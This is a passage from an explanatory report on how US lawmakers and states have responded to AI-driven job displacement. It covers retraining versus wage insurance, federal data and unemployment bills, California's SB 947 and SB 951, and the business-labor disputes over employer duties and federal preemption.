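Where training ranks depends on the kind a government would fund. Several randomized trials have tested industry-specific programs, and on that evidence they would rank at the top of the table, at least for the kind of people they admit. A plan that only made existing courses free would stay in third place.

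An exact comparison between the evidence and public opinion would require figures for each policy. Retraining was the favorite in the experiments by Magistro and colleagues. Wage insurance has the best evidence, but only about a third of workers in the Milken-Harris poll would take a lower-paid job that came with it.

Their preference for retraining isn't unreasonable, because wage insurance is based on the assumption that they won't get back to their old pay. But they may be no more likely to get back to it with training than with wage insurance. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study of TAA workers in Virginia, found that the two may have similar long-run effects on employment and earnings.

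Wage insurance would probably cost less than training. TAA as a whole spent $441 million on 21,286 participants in 2021, or about $20,700 each, mostly on training and extended benefits. The average wage insurance recipient claimed about $5,600 in total. A new program could let displaced workers of any age choose between the two, as TAA did for those over 50, and the government would save money on those who preferred to go straight back to work.

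## What lawmakers have done with the agreement

Members of both parties have sponsored bills on AI and jobs, but Congress does not appear to have passed any of them by early December 2026. California and Connecticut have passed laws that mostly require employers to disclose their use of AI or keep a human involved in decisions. None of these measures offers displaced workers much money.

The Milken-Harris poll probably had little influence on this legislation. Most of the federal bills predate its release in May 2026, and the unions behind California's laws cited polls only in general terms.

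### Bills to measure AI's effect on jobs

On November 5, 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. It would require major companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department, which would publish the results. According to Fox News, the quarterly reports would also cover hiring, as well as positions left unfilled because AI had automated the work. Counting unfilled positions would capture some of the losses that New York's layoff form misses.

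The Senate sent the bill to its Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, as U.S. Congress' *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) records. Two Democrats, Steven Horsford and Sara Jacobs, introduced a House version in June 2026 with James Moylan, Guam's Republican delegate. Moylan is the only Republican among the three House sponsors Giella names, and as a delegate he can't vote on the final passage of bills. The bill was still pending on December 3.

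A second data bill has more Republican support. Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the AI Workforce PREPARE Act in December 2025, and two other Republicans and two Democrats have co-sponsored it. Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) reports that the bill would set up a research hub in the Labor Department, track how workers move between jobs affected by AI, and encourage companies to share data. Its main requirement for employers is that they disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff.

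People who disagree about how AI will affect employment can support these bills because each side expects better data to support their view. Hawley said experts project that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within five years. At a hearing in July 2026, where Banks and the Colorado Democrat John Hickenlooper promoted the PREPARE Act, most expert witnesses played down mass unemployment and expected AI to change tasks within jobs.

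*How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, by the AI governance research group GovAI, counts six bills explicitly about AI and the labor market between March 2025 and March 2026. They mainly aim to improve data and support training. The table lists five of them and two later proposals.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Main content | Furthest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Hawley (R), Warner (D) | Quarterly company reports on AI and jobs | Senate committee |
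| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | Banks (R), with two Republicans and two Democrats | Federal data, research hub, disclosure in mass layoffs | Discussed at a Senate hearing |
| Workforce of the Future Act | Blunt Rochester, Hirono, Schiff (all D) | Federal study of AI's effects and the skills workers need | Introduced |
| AI Workforce Training Act | Gottheimer (D), Lawler (R) | Tax break for employers that train staff in AI | Introduced |
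| Economy of the Future Commission Act | Warner (D), Rounds (R) | Commission to propose ways to help workers adapt | Introduced |
| Great American AI Act | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | National AI rules, including provisions on layoffs | Discussion draft |
| Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act | Wyden (D) | Longer unemployment benefits if joblessness jumps | Introduced |

The sixth bill on GovAI's list is the Investing in Tomorrow's Workforce Act of 2026. Earlier bills of that name would have funded training for workers whose jobs were threatened by automation.

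Congress's failure to pass the six bills is weak evidence against public agreement, because only about 2 percent of the bills introduced in a typical recent Congress become law. If each of the six had that chance independently, the probability that none would pass is 0.98⁶, or about 89 percent. A "historic consensus" ought to improve a bill's chances, but six bills are too few to show whether it has.

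Having sponsors from both parties also doesn't guarantee that a bill gets a vote. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported in September that Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders to schedule a vote on their own AI bill. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse.

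GovAI questions a more basic assumption behind the data bills, that anyone can reliably attribute a layoff to AI. A company may install software, lose a customer and reorganize in the same quarter. If a law requires it to say how many of the resulting layoffs were due to AI, its answer could be little better than a guess.

### Money for training and unemployment

The AI Workforce Training Act would give companies a tax break worth 30 percent of approved training costs, up to $2,500 per worker each year. The conservative outlet Liberty Nation describes it as a deduction, but it is more likely a credit. GovAI mentions employer tax credits among the six bills' measures, and a 30 percent deduction would make little sense when companies can already deduct training as a business expense. As a credit, it would return $450 on a $1,500 course. Much of the money would probably go to training that companies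 would have paid for anyway.

The other support GovAI mentions consists of pilots and grants. GovAI doesn't mention wage insurance, which has the best evidence of the six policies in the poll. It also questions whether training programs could grow fast enough if AI displaced workers faster than past technologies did.

Congress has extended Pell grants, the main federal grants for low-income college students, to job training courses lasting from eight to just under 15 weeks. It made the change through the tax and spending act that President Trump signed on July 4, 2025, not through an AI bill, and the change took effect on July 1, 2026. No Democrat voted for the act, but members of both parties had sponsored earlier bills to make the same change, so the final vote is a poor guide to how much the parties disagreed about training.

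This is the closest Congress has come to the community college policy in the poll, but it has limits as a response to AI. Governors must approve the courses, each course must have run for at least a year, and at least 70 percent of students must finish and 70 percent must find work. These rules protect students from useless courses but delay money for new ones. Aid also normally depends on income from two years earlier, so a well-paid accountant who has just lost their job may not qualify unless the college adjusts the calculation.

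The Trump administration has mostly tried to redirect existing training money. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it directed agencies to prioritize AI skills in existing education and training programs and to use discretionary funds to retrain displaced workers. An executive order in April 2025 set a goal of more than a million new apprentices. But the administration's budget request for 2026 would have merged many job training programs into a single grant to states and cut their total funding.

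GovCIO Media's *Lawmakers Eye Coordinated Strategy for AI Workforce Development* describes agencies expanding their own workforce programs, but no large federal program specifically for workers displaced by AI appears to have begun. The law firm Steptoe (2026) listed only one enacted law in its August tracker of selected AI bills, which deals with intimate images posted without consent.

Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, proposed more direct help on October 23. According to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026), his bill would double the duration of unemployment benefits to 52 weeks if the jobless rate jumped. Someone who received $450 a week and needed all 26 extra weeks would get another $11,700. Paying that to a million people would cost $11.7 billion, far more than a research hub or a commission would.

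### A veto, a new law and two unfinished bills

California's No Robo Bosses Act took two attempts. Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed the first version, SB 7, in October 2025. It would have stopped employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire people, and required them to notify employees and job applicants in writing when they used AI in such decisions. In his veto message, quoted by National Law Review, Newsom objected to "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses that used "even the most innocuous tools".

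The bill's author, State Senator Jerry McNerney, brought it back as SB 947. It passed the Assembly 53–14 and the Senate 28–10, according to his office. These totals don't break down the vote by party, but Republicans held ten of the Senate's 40 seats after the 2024 election and may have cast all ten votes against the bill.

SB 947, which Newsom signed on September 30, 2026, requires employers who rely primarily on an automated system to have a human corroborate the decision with other relevant information, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). Neither that report nor the Governor of California's announcement, *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), mentions a general duty to notify workers about AI tools. McNerney may have dropped that part of SB 7 to avoid a second veto.

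Union pressure probably explains the outcome better than general public agreement. Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that union leaders pushed nine AI bills and warned that Newsom's decisions would affect their support for any presidential run. They won seven, and Newsom vetoed the other two, which would have protected health care workers.

On the same day, Newsom signed SB 951, which comes closer to the advance notice policy in the poll but won't give workers any more time. It adds information about AI to notices that California employers already had to send before mass layoffs, relocations and closures. It applies only when AI or automation "wholly or substantially" causes the job losses, so employers and workers may disagree about whether it applies. The law takes effect in July 2027, and the state will publish quarterly totals.

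Connecticut passed a similar requirement as part of a broader law that took effect in October 2026. According to Giella, employers there must state in layoff notices whether the cuts are connected to AI or other technology.

Other state bills have not got as far. A broader California bill on automated decisions, AB 1018, stalled in 2025. LAist reported that its opponents included the technology group TechNet, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and a policy official in the state's courts. The official warned that judges might lose tools for estimating defendants' risk of reoffending. A bill that covers more activities is likely to attract more opponents, even if each objects to only one part.

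New York's legislature passed the AI Labor Information Act in 2026, with votes from both parties, according to its Senate sponsor. New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026) says the act would cover publicly traded companies and businesses with more than 50 employees. Each year they would report how many workers AI had displaced, how many jobs it had created and how many vacancies they had left unfilled because of it. These reports are related to the poll's impact assessments, but companies would file them after the changes had happened, too late to alter their plans.

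Governor Kathy Hochul had not signed the bill by September 4, when *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026) reported that the bill's supporters were urging her to act.

### Two kinds of bipartisanship

In November 2026, the Center for Data Innovation described two alliances that would do very different things for workers. It expects one, between progressive Democrats and populist Republicans, to favor limits on data centers, pauses in AI development, and heavy taxes on AI companies or a public stake in their wealth. Its example is the "pro-human" AI movement around Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser.

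The other alliance would unite members of both parties who want AI to spread faster. They would combine safeguards, such as making data centers pay their share of electricity costs, with public money for research and for AI in health care and other services. The Center openly prefers this alliance, which it calls "pragmatic". It accepts a role for retraining and the safety net but puts more weight on helping businesses adopt technology, redesign jobs and create new ones.

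The Center's preference affects how it describes the choice. A lawmaker could want faster adoption and also want to tax the profits from it to pay displaced workers. The data bills don't fit neatly into either alliance. The Center counts lawmakers' interest in AI's effects on workers as common ground for the pragmatists, but Hawley, whom it links to the populists, sponsors the bill with the heavier reporting requirements.

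### Two panels with different jobs

The Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit that works on American technological competitiveness, ran a task force with the chipmaker Nvidia on AI and work. The task force's final report, *Realizing AI's Promise for All Americans*, came out in December 2026 with 19 recommendations for governments and others to design or carry out within one to two years.

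One recommendation is a Labor Department partnership to combine data from companies, states and colleges. Three would widen access to AI tools, and six concern education. The other nine cover help for workers and ways to spread AI's gains. Nvidia benefits when more people and businesses use AI, so the proposals for subsidized accounts and usage credits would serve its interests as well as the public's.

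The task force's most distinctive idea is to expand support for workers only if the labor market reaches trigger points agreed on in advance. Wyden's bill works similarly. A trigger could help Congress reach a deal because members who doubt that AI will destroy jobs can expect the program to cost little, while those who fear mass layoffs can expect it to start when workers need it.

The task force warns that low national unemployment can hide concentrated disruption. If AI put 500,000 people out of work in a labor force of roughly 170 million, the unemployment rate would rise by only about 0.3 percentage points. A program that required a half-point rise would not start, even if most of the losses fell on a few occupations. Triggers based on occupations or regions would detect more of this disruption, but they need the kind of data that Congress has yet to fund.

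The Commission on AI and the Future of the American Workforce has a broader political base but has made no recommendations so far. Its leaders are Gina Raimondo, a Democrat and former commerce secretary, and Paul Ryan, a Republican and former House speaker. Two think tanks host it, the conservative American Enterprise Institute and the more liberal Urban Institute. Over a year, commissioners from business, labor, academia and government are to write policy "playbooks" for several possible futures.

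The commission hopes to influence presidential platforms and federal and state policy. Any agreement it reaches may be more useful to lawmakers than the task force's proposals, because its union and employer members would have had to settle some differences first. Neither panel can spend public money or impose rules.

### Where agreement breaks down

The bipartisan measures in Congress avoid the hardest question about funding. Research and commissions cost little, and a tax credit costs the Treasury money but doesn't require a vote for a new tax on a particular group. Longer benefits or large-scale retraining would force Congress to choose between borrowing, cutting other programs and raising taxes. Taxing AI companies is popular with voters, but it is part of the agenda that the Center for Data Innovation opposes.

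**Duties on employers** have already divided business and labor in California. Xinhua reports that the California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 947 and SB 951, citing compliance costs and possible penalties. CalChamber (2025) had welcomed the veto of SB 7, criticizing the bill's "sweeping approach" and calling for more targeted rules. In *Veto Request*, a letter to Newsom, Republican state senator Choi (2025) complained that SB 7 covered low-risk tools and decisions in which humans were also involved. Choi also thought it unfair that unions could waive the requirements in their own contracts.

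Businesses' objections are strongest when rules treat a scheduling program like a system that decides whom to fire. The paperwork would be especially expensive for small companies, and workers who got a notice about every piece of software would soon stop reading the notices.

The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) argues that people need protection from surveillance, discrimination and replacement by AI, and that humans must control the technology. In the federation's announcement, Liz Shuler, president of the national AFL-CIO, contrasted the new laws with the Trump administration's support for "self-regulation" by technology companies. Few workers have heard a clear plan for AI from their employer, which gives unions some reason for distrust. But New York's unused checkbox supports the doubts about disclosure rules.

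At least 82 percent of the leaders in the Milken-Harris poll supported advance notice, yet a large business lobby opposed SB 951, which only adds information to existing notices. The lobby represents California businesses of many sizes, while the poll asked executives of very large companies for their personal views. Still, the lobby's opposition suggests that executives who favor advance notice in a poll might not support a real bill.

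Deciding **whether federal or state law should govern AI** is another obstacle. The Great American AI Act, which a Republican and a Democrat released as a 269-page draft in June 2026, would override state AI laws. Fisher Phillips, a law firm that represents employers, says in *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework* that the bill would also affect how companies manage layoffs and treat workers who raise concerns about AI. Companies that operate nationally would gain from one set of rules, but workers in California could lose protections if Congress replaced state rules with weaker ones.

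Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, said states could not keep waiting for Washington, and Newsom spoke of acting "in the absence of federal leadership", according to ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). In the poll, 88 percent of leaders agreed that AI readiness needs a coordinated national response. Some of them may have wanted Congress to add to state laws, and others may have wanted it to replace those laws.

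Even the technology's name has become partisan. Trump had ordered US diplomats to call AI "super intelligence". On the day Newsom signed the worker laws, he also ordered California agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence".

The two alliances disagree most about whether to slow AI. Lawmakers can fund retraining or collect data without settling that question, which helps explain why those measures attract such varied sponsors. Mandatory impact assessments are harder to separate from the dispute, because some supporters will want them for the delay they cause.
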